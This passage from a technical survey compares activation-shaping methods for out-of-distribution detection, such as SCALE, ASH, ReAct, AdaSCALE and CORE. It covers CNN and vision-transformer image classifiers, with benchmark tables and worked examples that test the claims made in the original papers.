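An image can therefore score high because its top logit is large, because its activations are evenly spread, or both.

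The factor $e^r$ is guaranteed to leave the top class unchanged, as ODIN's temperature does, only if the last layer has no bias terms, because SCALE does not multiply those. Xu and colleagues present it as a general guarantee that accuracy stays the same. Their ResNet-50 did keep its accuracy of 76.18 per cent, compared with 75.51 per cent for ASH-S. As with ReAct, taking the labels from the original logits avoids any loss of accuracy.

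The next table gives AUROC in per cent for the same ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD test sets.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.08 | 79.70 | 90.63 | 88.70 | 89.06 |
| ReAct | 73.02 | 81.73 | 96.34 | 92.79 | 91.87 |
| ASH-S | 74.72 | 84.54 | 97.72 | 97.87 | 93.82 |
| SCALE | 77.35 | 85.37 | 98.02 | 97.63 | 93.95 |

Leaving the pruning out of ASH-S raised the near-OOD average by 1.7 points but the far-OOD average by only 0.06. On the four older test sets, removing it lowered average FPR95 from 22.80 to 20.05 per cent. With a DenseNet-101, AUROC rose from 95.25 to 96.16 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 87.76 to 88.44 per cent on CIFAR-100. The gains were consistent, but ASH-S with pruning had already achieved most of the improvement over the energy score.

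### The argument that pruning does harm

Xu and colleagues support SCALE with a model of the activations. Both groups of images have the rectified Gaussian distribution that ReAct's model uses for ID activations, each with its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The argument needs one condition:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sigma_{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma_{\text{OOD}}}$$

It follows from their assumption that ID activations have a higher mean and the same variance. In ReAct's model, OOD activations instead have a wider spread around the same $\mu$. With a positive $\mu$, a wider spread also lowers the ratio for OOD images, so the condition can hold under both theories even though they differ on which group has the higher average activation.

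Write $\gamma = \mu/\sigma$, let $p$ be a fraction and let $z_p$ be the $p$-th quantile of the standard normal distribution. If the percentile lies above zero, the share of the total held by the largest activations is

$$\frac{Q_p}{Q} = \frac{(1-p)\,\gamma + \phi(z_p)}{\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are again the normal density and cumulative probability. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 for ID images and 0 for OOD images, with $p = 0.85$.

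| | Share held by the top 15% | Reduction of the sum by pruning | $r$ | Factor $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 44% | 56% | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| OOD, $\gamma = 0$ | 58% | 42% | 1.71 | 5.5 |

Pruning removes a larger share of the total activation for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, which should bring their scores closer together. Rescaling multiplies the ID activations by a larger factor, which should move the scores apart. If pruning removes a larger share for OOD inputs instead, both effects reverse.

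Xu and colleagues prove that the ID share is smaller for some range of percentiles, but the exact model gives a stronger result. When $\sigma$ is fixed, raising $\gamma$ lowers the share of the largest activations at every percentile with a positive threshold, because it adds the same amount to every positive activation and so enlarges small activations proportionally more than large ones.

The proof relies on approximations, and one conclusion drawn from it is wrong. SCALE works best at $p = 85$ on the ResNet-50. Its near-OOD AUROC rises from 79.31 per cent at $p = 65$ to 81.36 at $p = 85$, then falls to 80.14 at $p = 90$ and 73.40 at $p = 95$, which is below the energy score's 75.89. The paper attributes the fall partly to a drop in the quantity

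$$C(p) = \frac{\phi(z_p)}{1-p}$$

But this quantity never drops. It is 1.55 at $p = 0.85$, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99.

Another explanation in the paper is more convincing. At $p = 95$, only about 100 of the 2,048 activations determine $Q_p$, which makes $r$ unreliable, and the exponential magnifies the errors. In the model with $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 9.6 at $p = 85$ and 232 at $p = 95$. If $Q_p$ is 10 per cent too low, the factor rises by 29 per cent at $p = 85$ and by 83 per cent at $p = 95$. At a high percentile, random variation in $r$ can therefore outweigh the information in the logits.

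The evidence for the model itself is mixed. On the ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues measured the activations before the ReLU and found a higher ratio $\mu/\sigma$ for ImageNet than for any of the five OOD sets, as the condition requires. They also tested whether the activations were normally distributed, taking p-values above 0.05 as support. The average p-values ranged from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. If the distributions were exactly normal, the p-values would average about 0.5, so these results suggest an imperfect fit.

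Like ReAct's model, the argument treats all units as interchangeable. Pruning can make the pattern across units clearer even when it lowers the sum. The detector with random activation values got useful information from that pattern alone.

### A test of SCALE's condition

In 2026, Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on the four standard OpenOOD setups. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The condition failed in three of the four. They also measured the difference between the shares held by the largest activations,

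$$\Gamma(p) = \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}} - \frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}}$$

which is positive when rescaling should separate the groups and negative when pruning should. Where the condition failed, $\Gamma$ was negative over a broad range of percentiles, so by SCALE's own reasoning pruning should separate better there.

ImageNet-1K is probably the setup that meets the condition. It is the only one where the sorted activation profiles show larger peaks for OOD images, and Xu and colleagues found that the condition held for the same architecture and dataset. On the three ResNet-18 networks, the largest activations were smaller for OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that this pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

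$\Gamma$ is described as negative for most percentiles, not all. Under SCALE's model, $\Gamma$ has the same sign at every percentile, so a change of sign would mean that the activations do not follow the model exactly.

$\Gamma$ describes sums of activations, not the ranking of images, so a negative $\Gamma$ alone does not show that pruning gives a better detector. The detection results are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over all the OpenOOD test sets, with each method at its best percentile.

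| ID set | Energy | Pruning (ASH-P) | Pruning and rescaling (ASH-S) | Rescaling (SCALE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 89.47 | 82.90 | 85.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 80.34 | 81.52 | 81.29 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.51 | 88.02 | 90.51 | 90.29 |
| ImageNet-1K | 84.03 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 |

SCALE beat pruning alone on three of the four setups, and the condition failed on three, so in at least two setups rescaling gave the better detector although its condition failed. The best percentile may have fallen in the range where $\Gamma$ favours rescaling. The average shares may also be uninformative about the images near the boundary between the groups. In either case, the condition is a poor guide to which operation to choose.

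SCALE's claim is partly correct. Rescaling accounts for most of the gain on the two ImageNet datasets, where SCALE raised AUROC by 2.8 and 6.4 points and pruning alone raised it by 0.5 and 1.4. Rescaling without pruning also avoids the loss of accuracy. But the claim that pruning is harmful does not hold in general. Pruning alone improved on the energy score in three setups, as it had in the original ASH experiments. Adding pruning to rescaling changed AUROC by less than a point in either direction, except on CIFAR-10, where it lowered AUROC by 2.3 points.

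Xu and colleagues found that AUROC declined steadily as they pruned more. Their finding is compatible with these results if light pruning helps but each further step removes something useful.

The CIFAR-10 results are a more serious problem for SCALE than the dispute over pruning. Rescaling lowered AUROC by 4.8 points on a ResNet-18, although in the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues it had raised AUROC from 92.53 to 96.16 per cent on a DenseNet-101. The earlier experiment also included no near-OOD images or handwritten digits. Under the condition, rescaling should do harm, as it did on ResNet-18, when unfamiliar images have flatter activations than familiar ones, because SCALE then amplifies the unfamiliar images more.

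### Other ways to compute and apply the factor

*AdaSCALE* describes LTS (2024) as multiplying the logits by $r^2$ instead of the activations by $e^r$. For the two example vectors, its factors are 1.56 and 3.31. Once $r$ exceeds 2, $r^2$ is less sensitive to changes in $r$ than $e^r$ is, so errors at high percentiles should affect LTS less. *Catalyst* multiplies the detection score by a factor computed from the feature maps before the network averages them into the penultimate vector.

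AdaSCALE changes the percentile from image to image. It starts from the observation that a small change to the input shifts the largest activations more for OOD images than for ID images. The version of January 2026 works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the image, and select the 5 per cent of pixel values with the smallest absolute gradients.
2. Move each selected value by $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and run the changed image through the network.
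3. Take the 1 per cent of units with the largest original activations, and add up the absolute changes in their activations. Call the sum $D$.
4. Take the 5 per cent of units with the largest original activations, and add up their activations after the change, counting negative values as zero. Call the sum $C$.
5. Compute $V = 10D + C$, and find the share $F$ of ID validation images with a value of $V$ no higher than this one.
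6. Set the percentile to

$$p = p_{\min} + (1-F)(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

An image with a large shift gets a high $F$ and a low percentile, so more of its activations enter $Q_p$ and $r$ falls. AdaSCALE-A multiplies the activations by $e^r$, as SCALE does, and AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by $r^2$, as LTS does. Suppose the percentile for the vector (5, 3, 1, 1, 0) can range from 60, which keeps the top two entries, to 80, which keeps only the top one. If the image looks unfamiliar and $F = 1$, $r$ is 10/8 and $e^r$ is about 3.5. If it looks familiar and $F = 0$, $r$ is 10/5 and $e^r$ is about 7.4.

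*AdaSCALE* includes the term $C$ to keep the factor from overwhelming the logits. $C$ seems to work against the method, because it tends to be higher for ID images and so makes them look less familiar, but including it lowered the average near-OOD FPR95 over eight networks from 68.90 to 61.17 per cent.

AdaSCALE's perturbation resembles ODIN's but serves a different purpose and hardly depends on the gradient. Perturbing randomly chosen pixel values worked about as well as AdaSCALE's gradient-based selection, while perturbing those with the largest gradients made detection worse. Perturbing every pixel value, as ODIN does, lowered near-OOD AUROC on a ResNet-50 from 78.98 to 73.08 per cent. Random selection also needs no backward pass, so it takes 1.56 times as long as SCALE, compared with 2.91 times for the gradient version.

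The next table shows FPR95 / AUROC in per cent, averaged over eight ImageNet networks (six convolutional networks and two transformers). OptFS is the activation curve of Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 79.13 / 69.66 | 58.88 / 83.33 |
| ReAct | 74.25 / 72.50 | 43.03 / 87.67 |
| ASH | 83.34 / 61.11 | 57.99 / 74.38 |
| SCALE | 76.71 / 70.42 | 50.56 / 84.06 |
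| LTS | 75.76 / 73.93 | 47.33 / 84.51 |
| OptFS | 71.91 / 73.88 | 38.25 / 89.67 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 61.17 / 80.50 | 30.11 / 92.73 |
| AdaSCALE-L | 62.00 / 80.18 | 29.96 / 92.71 |

According to the abstract, AdaSCALE has a lower FPR95 than OptFS by 14.94 per cent on near-OOD sets and 21.67 per cent on far-OOD sets. These are relative reductions, equal to 10.7 and 8.3 percentage points. The near-OOD result is for AdaSCALE-A and the far-OOD result is for AdaSCALE-L.

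The averages come from detectors with $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ tuned for each network, while the other settings were chosen once on a ResNet-50. Fixing $p_{\min}$ at 60 and tuning only $p_{\max}$ raised AdaSCALE-A's FPR95 to 62.29 and 32.72 per cent, still well below OptFS's. The method also needs very little ID data. With 10 validation images instead of 5,000, near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell by less than half a point.

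The activation shift $D$ is a better detector on its own than *AdaSCALE* suggests. On the ResNet-50's near-OOD sets, it had an AUROC of 72.32 per cent, compared with 64.52 for the energy score and 74.20 for SCALE, although its FPR95 of 79.81 per cent was worse than both. The shift therefore contains information that the logits lack, and much of AdaSCALE's gain may come from combining the two.

AdaSCALE's gain over SCALE was smaller in an independent comparison. On a ResNet-50, *AdaSCALE* reports an increase in near-OOD AUROC from 74.20 to 78.98 per cent and in far-OOD AUROC from 95.39 to 96.14. Guglielmo and Masana measured an increase from 90.42 to 91.62 per cent over the OpenOOD sets. AdaSCALE's near-OOD average also includes ImageNet-O, and the plain energy score does much worse on that average than on OpenOOD's. On the three ResNet-18 setups, AdaSCALE-A was 0.3 to 1.5 points better than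 SCALE.

AdaSCALE shares SCALE's weakness on CIFAR-10 in that comparison. AdaSCALE-A had an AUROC of 86.70 per cent and AdaSCALE-L 77.76, both below the energy score's 90.00. *AdaSCALE* had reported that both variants beat the energy score on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet, so adapting the percentile to each image did not remove the dependence on the network.

### Separating what the classifier uses

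ActSub (2025), short for activation subspaces, starts from the last layer's weights. A singular value decomposition of the weight matrix finds perpendicular directions in the space of feature vectors and ranks them by how strongly the layer amplifies them. ActSub uses these directions to split each feature vector into two parts:

$$h(x) = h_{\text{decisive}}(x) + h_{\text{insignificant}}(x)$$

The decisive part lies along the directions that affect the logits most, and the insignificant part contains the rest. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 2,048 activations feed 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the logits. These directions still affect $r$, so two images with identical logits can get different scaling factors from SCALE.

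ActSub treats the insignificant part of the activations as useful for detecting far-OOD images and as interference for near-OOD ones. This part separated far-OOD images better than the full activations did, which the paper attributes to training leaving it largely unchanged. For near-OOD images, reshaping worked better when it used only the decisive part. ActSub combines a score from each part and improves on SCALE.

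## Results across architectures

Djurisic and colleagues developed ASH, and Xu and colleagues developed SCALE, on convolutional networks whose penultimate activations are never negative. Most strong ImageNet classifiers no longer have this property. Of the ten high-scoring models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only a RegNet and a ResNet-152 use ReLU at the penultimate layer, and the others produce both positive and negative activations. On such networks clipping still improves the energy score, but rescaling becomes unreliable and pruning can push detection far below chance.

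### Where negative activations come from

With ReLU, a ResNet's feature vector often contains many small values and a few large ones, but none below zero. Newer networks often use GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, instead:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Large positive values pass almost unchanged and very negative ones become almost zero, but moderately negative ones stay slightly negative, down to about −0.17. Vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information between them, use GELU. So does ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, uses a similar curve called SiLU, whose lowest value is about −0.28.

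Larger negative activations come from layer normalisation, which ConvNeXt and vision transformers apply shortly before the last linear layer. It computes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of one image's own activations, whereas batch normalisation uses statistics stored during training. The output for unit $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{z_i - m}{s} + \beta_i$$

with a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$ for each unit. The activations (1, 2, 6) have mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so before the learned scale and shift they become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). These values add up to zero, as they do for every image. Their overall size is fixed too, because doubling all the inputs also doubles $m$ and $s$ and leaves the result unchanged.

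In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) attribute ASH's failure on transformers to layer normalisation, which they say makes the features uniformly distributed. But layer normalisation fixes only the features' mean and spread, and a few activations can still be much larger than the rest. The paper's plots do show a clear difference between architectures. On a convolutional network, isolated units have OOD peaks above ReAct's threshold, whereas on a ViT the activations are symmetric, with no clear separation between ID and OOD images.

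### The rescaling factor with signed activations

SCALE's factor is $e^r$, where $r = Q/Q_p$, $Q$ is the sum of all activations, and $Q_p$ is the sum of the largest ones. If no activation is negative, $Q_p$ cannot exceed $Q$, so the factor is at least $e \approx 2.72$. Negative activations lower $Q$ but usually not $Q_p$. In every row of the next table, $Q_p$ is the sum of the same top two of five activations.

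| Activations | $Q$ | $Q_p$ | $r$ | Factor $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| (3, 2, −1, −1, −2) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| (3, 2, −2, −2, −3) | −2 | 5 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The factor barely enlarges the vector in the second row and shrinks it in the third. In a ReLU network, a higher percentile leaves fewer activations in $Q_p$ and so raises $r$, but this relationship fails here. For the last vector, keeping five, four, three and two activations gives $r$ = 1, −2, −0.67 and −0.4, so $r$ falls and then rises. Near a percentile where $Q_p$ passes through zero, $r$ can take almost any value.

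Layer normalisation makes this problem likely. If all the learned scales were equal and the shifts summed to zero, $Q$ would be zero for every image, so $r$ would also be zero and SCALE would change nothing. In a real network the scales differ, so $Q$ varies, but it is only what remains after large positive and negative contributions cancel. It therefore no longer measures how evenly an image spreads its activation, which SCALE relies on.

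ASH-S uses the same factor. ASH-B, in its original form, divides $Q$ equally among the surviving units. For the last vector, it would replace the two strongest activations, 3 and 2, with −1 each, so the strongest evidence for a class would count against it.

### Pruning signed activations

Pruning does damage in networks with signed activations, even without a rescaling factor. ASH sorts activations by value rather than absolute value, so it removes the most negative ones first. An activation of −2 with a weight of −1, for example, adds 2 to a logit, and pruning deletes that contribution. ReLU networks have no activations below zero, and setting a small positive one to zero changes little.

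For a dog logit with weights (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), the table compares pruning all but the top two activations with clipping activations at 1.5.

| Image | Activations | Dog logit | After pruning | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | (1.5, 1, 0.5, −1, −2) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Woven cloth | (2.5, 0.5, −1, −1, −1) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

More than half of the dog's logit comes from negative activations multiplied by negative weights. Pruning removes this part, so the cloth then has the higher logit because its peak is larger. Clipping lowers only the peak and keeps the negative activations. Each vector's activations sum to zero, so SCALE would not change either one.

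Results from Mondal and colleagues come close to isolating this effect. VRA caps large activations, as ReAct does, but also sets those below a lower threshold to zero. On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 76.86 per cent for ReAct and 35.66 per cent for VRA. On the larger ViT-L/16, it was 81.07 per cent for ReAct and 16.70 per cent for VRA. The upper thresholds may also have differed, but there is no reason to expect capping alone to lower AUROC this much.

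### From ResNet to ConvNeXt and ViT

In April 2026, Guglielmo and Masana compared these methods on networks of both kinds. The entries are AUROC / FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the OpenOOD test sets, and FPR95 follows OpenOOD's convention. All networks except the first classify ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | Pruning (ASH-P) | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.00 / 48.24 | 89.31 / 51.12 | 89.47 / 52.55 | 85.18 / 71.77 | 90.24 / 40.16 |
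| ResNet-50 | 84.03 / 50.46 | 87.15 / 42.46 | 85.44 / 46.04 | 90.42 / 34.02 | 86.55 / 40.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 / 72.29 | 84.27 / 49.01 | 63.24 / 80.79 | 59.05 / 79.70 | 83.78 / 46.87 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 / 83.03 | 77.87 / 69.45 | 31.68 / 99.26 | 60.10 / 84.32 | 83.31 / 46.28 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 / 93.29 | 80.85 / 64.06 | 16.89 / 99.80 | 65.22 / 76.53 | 84.86 / 45.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 / 88.48 | 79.12 / 66.15 | 22.32 / 98.74 | 68.64 / 89.52 | 81.48 / 55.19 |

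Guglielmo and Masana tuned the competing methods on held-out OOD images and report each at its best setting. RAS, which replaces an image's activations with average ID values of the same rank, has nothing to tune. The comparison therefore favours the competitors, and poor settings are unlikely to explain their failures.

SCALE leads clearly on ResNet-50, the architecture on which Xu and colleagues tested their condition. On EfficientNet-B0, its AUROC is almost 18 points below the energy score's. SiLU's negative values are small, but across more than a thousand units they can add up to a large change in $Q$. On ConvNeXt-B, SCALE improves on the energy score by almost 6 points. These mixed results fit an uninformative scaling factor better than one that always shifts scores in the wrong direction. Computing both sums from absolute values would keep $r$ at 1 or more and test this explanation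 directly.

Rescaling can work on signed activations. AdaSCALE-A, which adapts the percentile to each image, reached AUROCs of 82.43 per cent on the ViT and 85.79 per cent on ConvNeXt-B, slightly above RAS on both. Its FPR95 was slightly worse (higher) than RAS's.

Pruning on ConvNeXt-B gave an AUROC of 16.89 per cent, so far below chance that reversing the sign of the score would give 83.11 per cent. This means that the largest activations on their own usually contribute more to the score for OOD images than for in-distribution ones, which also suggests why capping them helps so much on this architecture. ReAct raised AUROC from 58.18 to 88.18 per cent on iNaturalist and from 53.51 to 78.26 per cent on Textures, but its FPR95 on Textures was still 87.42 per cent, compared with 38.79 per cent for RAS.

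RAS may do better because it corrects both the highest and the lowest activations, while ReAct changes only the highest. On ConvNeXt-B and the ViT, the sorted activations of OOD images differ strongly from the ID profile at both extremes.

The paper claims that RAS beats every competitor in every setting except ResNet-50. This is true of FPR95 but not of AUROC, where ReAct was half a point better on EfficientNet-B0 and SCALE was better on ImageNet-200.

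### Failures on ReLU networks

Non-negative activations do not guarantee that the methods work. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ReAct, pruning and SCALE all did worse than the plain energy score on both measures. With the same architecture, ReAct raised AUROC by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200. Yang and colleagues found that ReAct lowered average AUROC from 77.2 to 75.9 per cent on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. It helped on shrunken scenes and textures but lowered AUROC on handwritten digits from 76.8 to 55.7 per cent.

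Results for ReAct disagree most strikingly on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. ReAct left FPR95 almost unchanged in Djurisic and colleagues' experiments, but Mondal and colleagues report that it raised FPR95 from 31.72 to 82.00 per cent and lowered AUROC from 93.51 to 76.46. Their test sets include the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but these do not seem to explain the increase, because the energy score's FPR95 was only about 5 points higher than in the earlier experiments. A clipping threshold set too low for this network could explain it, since too low a threshold also made ReAct perform badly on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50.

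### Does ReAct help on transformers?

Three papers tested ReAct on vision transformers trained for ImageNet-1K. Swin is a transformer that combines information within small windows of the image, and T, B and L stand for tiny, base and large. The entries are average AUROC in per cent.

| Network | Source | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Guglielmo and Masana | 81.0 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 68.6 |
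| ViT-B/16 | Yang and colleagues | 79.9 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mondal and colleagues | 77.4 | 67.7 | 76.9 | – |
| ViT-L/16 | Mondal and colleagues | 78.4 | 70.1 | 81.1 | – |
| Swin-T | Guglielmo and Masana | 82.5 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| Swin-B | Yang and colleagues | 85.0 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

ReAct improves on the energy score in every row, by between 2.5 and 11 points. It stays within 3 points of the softmax score and is worse in two rows. On ResNet-50, ReAct beat the softmax score by 5.6 points in Guglielmo and Masana's experiments and by 7.4 in Yang and colleagues'. On transformers, clipping seems mainly to improve a weak energy score, and someone who uses the softmax score has much less to gain.

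On the ViT-L/16, ReAct had a higher AUROC than the energy and softmax scores but a worse FPR95, at 76.16 per cent compared with 74.89 for the energy score and 70.59 for the softmax score. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, however, ReAct had the lowest FPR95 of all 17 methods on the ViT-B/16, at 57.7 per cent.

The energy score offers the best clue to why the ViT-B/16 results disagree, because it has no percentile or other setting to choose. Its AUROC still differs by 7 points between the first two rows. The choice of test sets does not explain this gap, since over the five sets that both papers used, the energy score averages 72.4 per cent in one and 79.5 in the other. The softmax score averages 81.0 and 79.9 on the same sets. The two networks therefore probably differ in how the overall level of the logits varies between ID and OOD images, since that level affects the energy score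 but not the softmax score.

The two networks are different. Guglielmo and Masana used weights from the torchvision library, whose standard ViT-B/16 was trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Yang and colleagues used weights from the timm library, whose default version was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The energy score's advantage on the timm network was greatest on the two near-OOD sets, at 12.7 points on SSB-hard and 11.8 on NINCO. On Textures, the energy score was 1.8 points worse.

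Extra pretraining does not always help. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, compared pairs of small transformers with the same architecture, using the softmax score and measuring average precision for OOD images. The network with large-scale pretraining was 7.6 points better in one pair but 3.3 points worse in the DeiT3 pair. The other training choices also differed between the DeiT3 networks, so pretraining alone may not explain the worse result.

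Pretraining also changes which images are unfamiliar to a network. Kuang and Wong point out that a network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection has already been trained on the images in ImageNet-O, a set of difficult OOD images. SSB-hard also consists of other ImageNet categories, so such a network may have learned to recognise many of them before it was trained on the 1,000 ID classes.

Comparing FPR95 values cannot resolve the disagreement, because the two papers probably define the metric in opposite ways. For the softmax score with ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, they report almost the same AUROC (88.4 and 88.2 per cent) but FPR95s of 43.3 and 52.4 per cent.

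Guglielmo and Masana also compare their results with the methods on OpenOOD's public leaderboard. Generalised entropy had an AUROC of 85.33 per cent and an FPR95 of 47.65 per cent on ViT-B/16, and 86.17 and 45.00 per cent on Swin-T. It outperformed ReAct and RAS on both networks, although it changes no activations. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a general background distribution had the highest AUROCs, 87.60 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 86.74 per cent on Swin-T.

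### Results on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues' hand-checked NINCO photographs give the cleanest evidence for near-OOD images. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Network | Source | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Guglielmo and Masana | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 79.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Guglielmo and Masana | 78.1 | 66.0 | 75.4 | 61.3 |
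| ViT-B/16 | Yang and colleagues | 79.4 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 69.9 |
| Swin-T | Guglielmo and Masana | 81.7 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 72.6 |
| Swin-B | Yang and colleagues | 85.8 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 |

Across architectures, clipping improves on the softmax score here by at most 1.8 points, on a ResNet-50, and it is 2.7 points worse on the torchvision ViT. Only SCALE on ResNet-50 improves on the softmax score by more than 2 points. ReAct's large improvement over the softmax score on ResNet-50 therefore comes mostly from far-OOD images.

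The choice of network matters more than clipping. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the plain softmax score on Swin-B was almost 6 points better than ReAct on ResNet-50. Swin-B is also a larger and more accurate classifier, so this difference is not evidence that transformers are inherently better.

### ODIN on transformers

ODIN scored below the energy score on all four of OpenOOD's standard ResNet setups, with AUROCs of 86.26 per cent on CIFAR-10, 79.49 on CIFAR-100, 87.13 on ImageNet-200 and 83.58 on ImageNet-1K. It beat the softmax score on only two of them, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. On transformers and the MLP-Mixer, a related architecture that processes image patches with fully connected layers instead of convolutions or attention, ODIN always scored below the softmax score. The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in per cent.

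| Network and ID set | Softmax | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 77.40 / 69.84 | 72.60 / 69.25 | 67.65 / 73.96 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1K | 78.40 / 70.59 | 74.51 / 70.35 | 70.11 / 74.89 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | 82.48 / 57.92 | 71.24 / 85.43 | 78.08 / 78.68 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 82.86 / 67.01 | 69.53 / 69.20 | 82.84 / 63.95 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 73.07 / 83.97 | 66.47 / 78.71 | 75.30 / 79.90 |

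The Swin-T row comes from Guglielmo and Masana and the others from Mondal and colleagues. ODIN's AUROC is 4 to 13 points below the softmax score's. But its FPR95 is slightly lower on the two ViTs and 5 points lower on the MLP-Mixer for CIFAR-100, so with ODIN these models accept fewer OOD images as in-distribution at that threshold.

None of these experiments separates the effect of temperature from that of perturbation, but comparing ODIN with the other scores suggests which is responsible for its results. On the ViTs, ODIN falls between the softmax score and the energy score. Temperature scaling alone could produce this, because it gives the gaps between logits more weight. On Swin-T and the MLP-Mixers, the perturbation is the more likely cause, because ODIN is worse than both scores and also worse than the top logit, which reached 81.14 per cent on Swin-T.

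On Swin-T, ODIN did worse than the softmax score on all five test sets. The loss was largest on OpenImage-O, where AUROC fell from 85.77 to 68.93 per cent. This result gives no evidence that ODIN's premise, a stronger response from ID images, carries over to transformers. ODIN was also slow when Guglielmo and Masana timed the methods on a ResNet-18, taking 4.86 times as long as the energy score, compared with 1.01 times for ReAct.

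GradNorm, the score based on weight gradients, failed more severely. Its AUROC was 83.34 per cent on ResNet-50 but 40.76 on ViT-B/16 and 40.32 on Swin-T. Layer normalisation offers a partial explanation. It fixes the overall size of the activations, so the feature norm, one of GradNorm's two factors, loses much of its information.

### Using the direction of the features

The method that Yang and colleagues propose avoids the sign problem by never treating large and small activations differently. CORE, short for confidence and residual, splits the feature vector $h$ into a part along the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class and a residual perpendicular to it:

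$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

CORE uses a few training images to find the average direction of the residual for each class. For a new image, it measures the cosine between the image's residual and the average direction for the predicted class. It then standardises this cosine and the energy score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images, and adds them.

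Suppose the dog weights are (1, 0), and the residuals of dog photographs point on average along (0, 1). The feature vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a dog logit of 3, so the logit cannot separate them. Their residuals, (0, 4) and (0, −4), can separate them because their cosines with (0, 1) are 1 and −1.

The energy score can detect differences in the residual because it uses the logits of all classes, although the paper concludes that no score computed from logits can do so. If the cat weights are (0, 1), the two images have cat logits of 4 and −4, and their energy scores differ. The perpendicular split also does not make the two signals statistically independent, contrary to what the paper suggests. Their correlation on ID images was below 0.1 for both transformers, 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the Wide ResNet.

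The combination nevertheless works well on ImageNet:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.0 / 67.7 | 79.3 / 60.7 | 84.0 / 44.8 |
| Residual direction alone (AUROC) | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| ReAct | 86.2 / 49.9 | 81.8 / 57.7 | 86.7 / 41.4 |
| ASH | 83.7 / 62.6 | 36.8 / 98.5 | 53.4 / 77.5 |
| SCALE | 86.7 / 52.0 | 71.0 / 72.8 | 85.0 / 44.8 |
| CORE | 86.7 / 51.2 | 84.3 / 61.8 | 90.7 / 37.2 |

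The entries are AUROC / FPR95 in per cent, averaged over eight OOD sets. CORE's AUROC is the highest on both transformers and equals SCALE's on ResNet-50 to one decimal place. ReAct has a lower FPR95 than CORE on ResNet-50 and the ViT. The residual direction alone beats the energy score on all three networks, so it contains information that clipping does not use.

Unlike ReAct, CORE needs class labels for its training images, but about 13 images per class were enough. That small sample put some competing methods at a disadvantage. A nearest-neighbour detector on the ViT had an AUROC of 44.8 per cent with 1 per cent of the training data and 77.8 per cent with all of it. With all the data, CORE led the best distance-based method on the ViT by only 0.3 points (85.1 per cent to 84.8). On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, a combination of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances beat CORE by more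 than 5 points.

### Vision-language and text models

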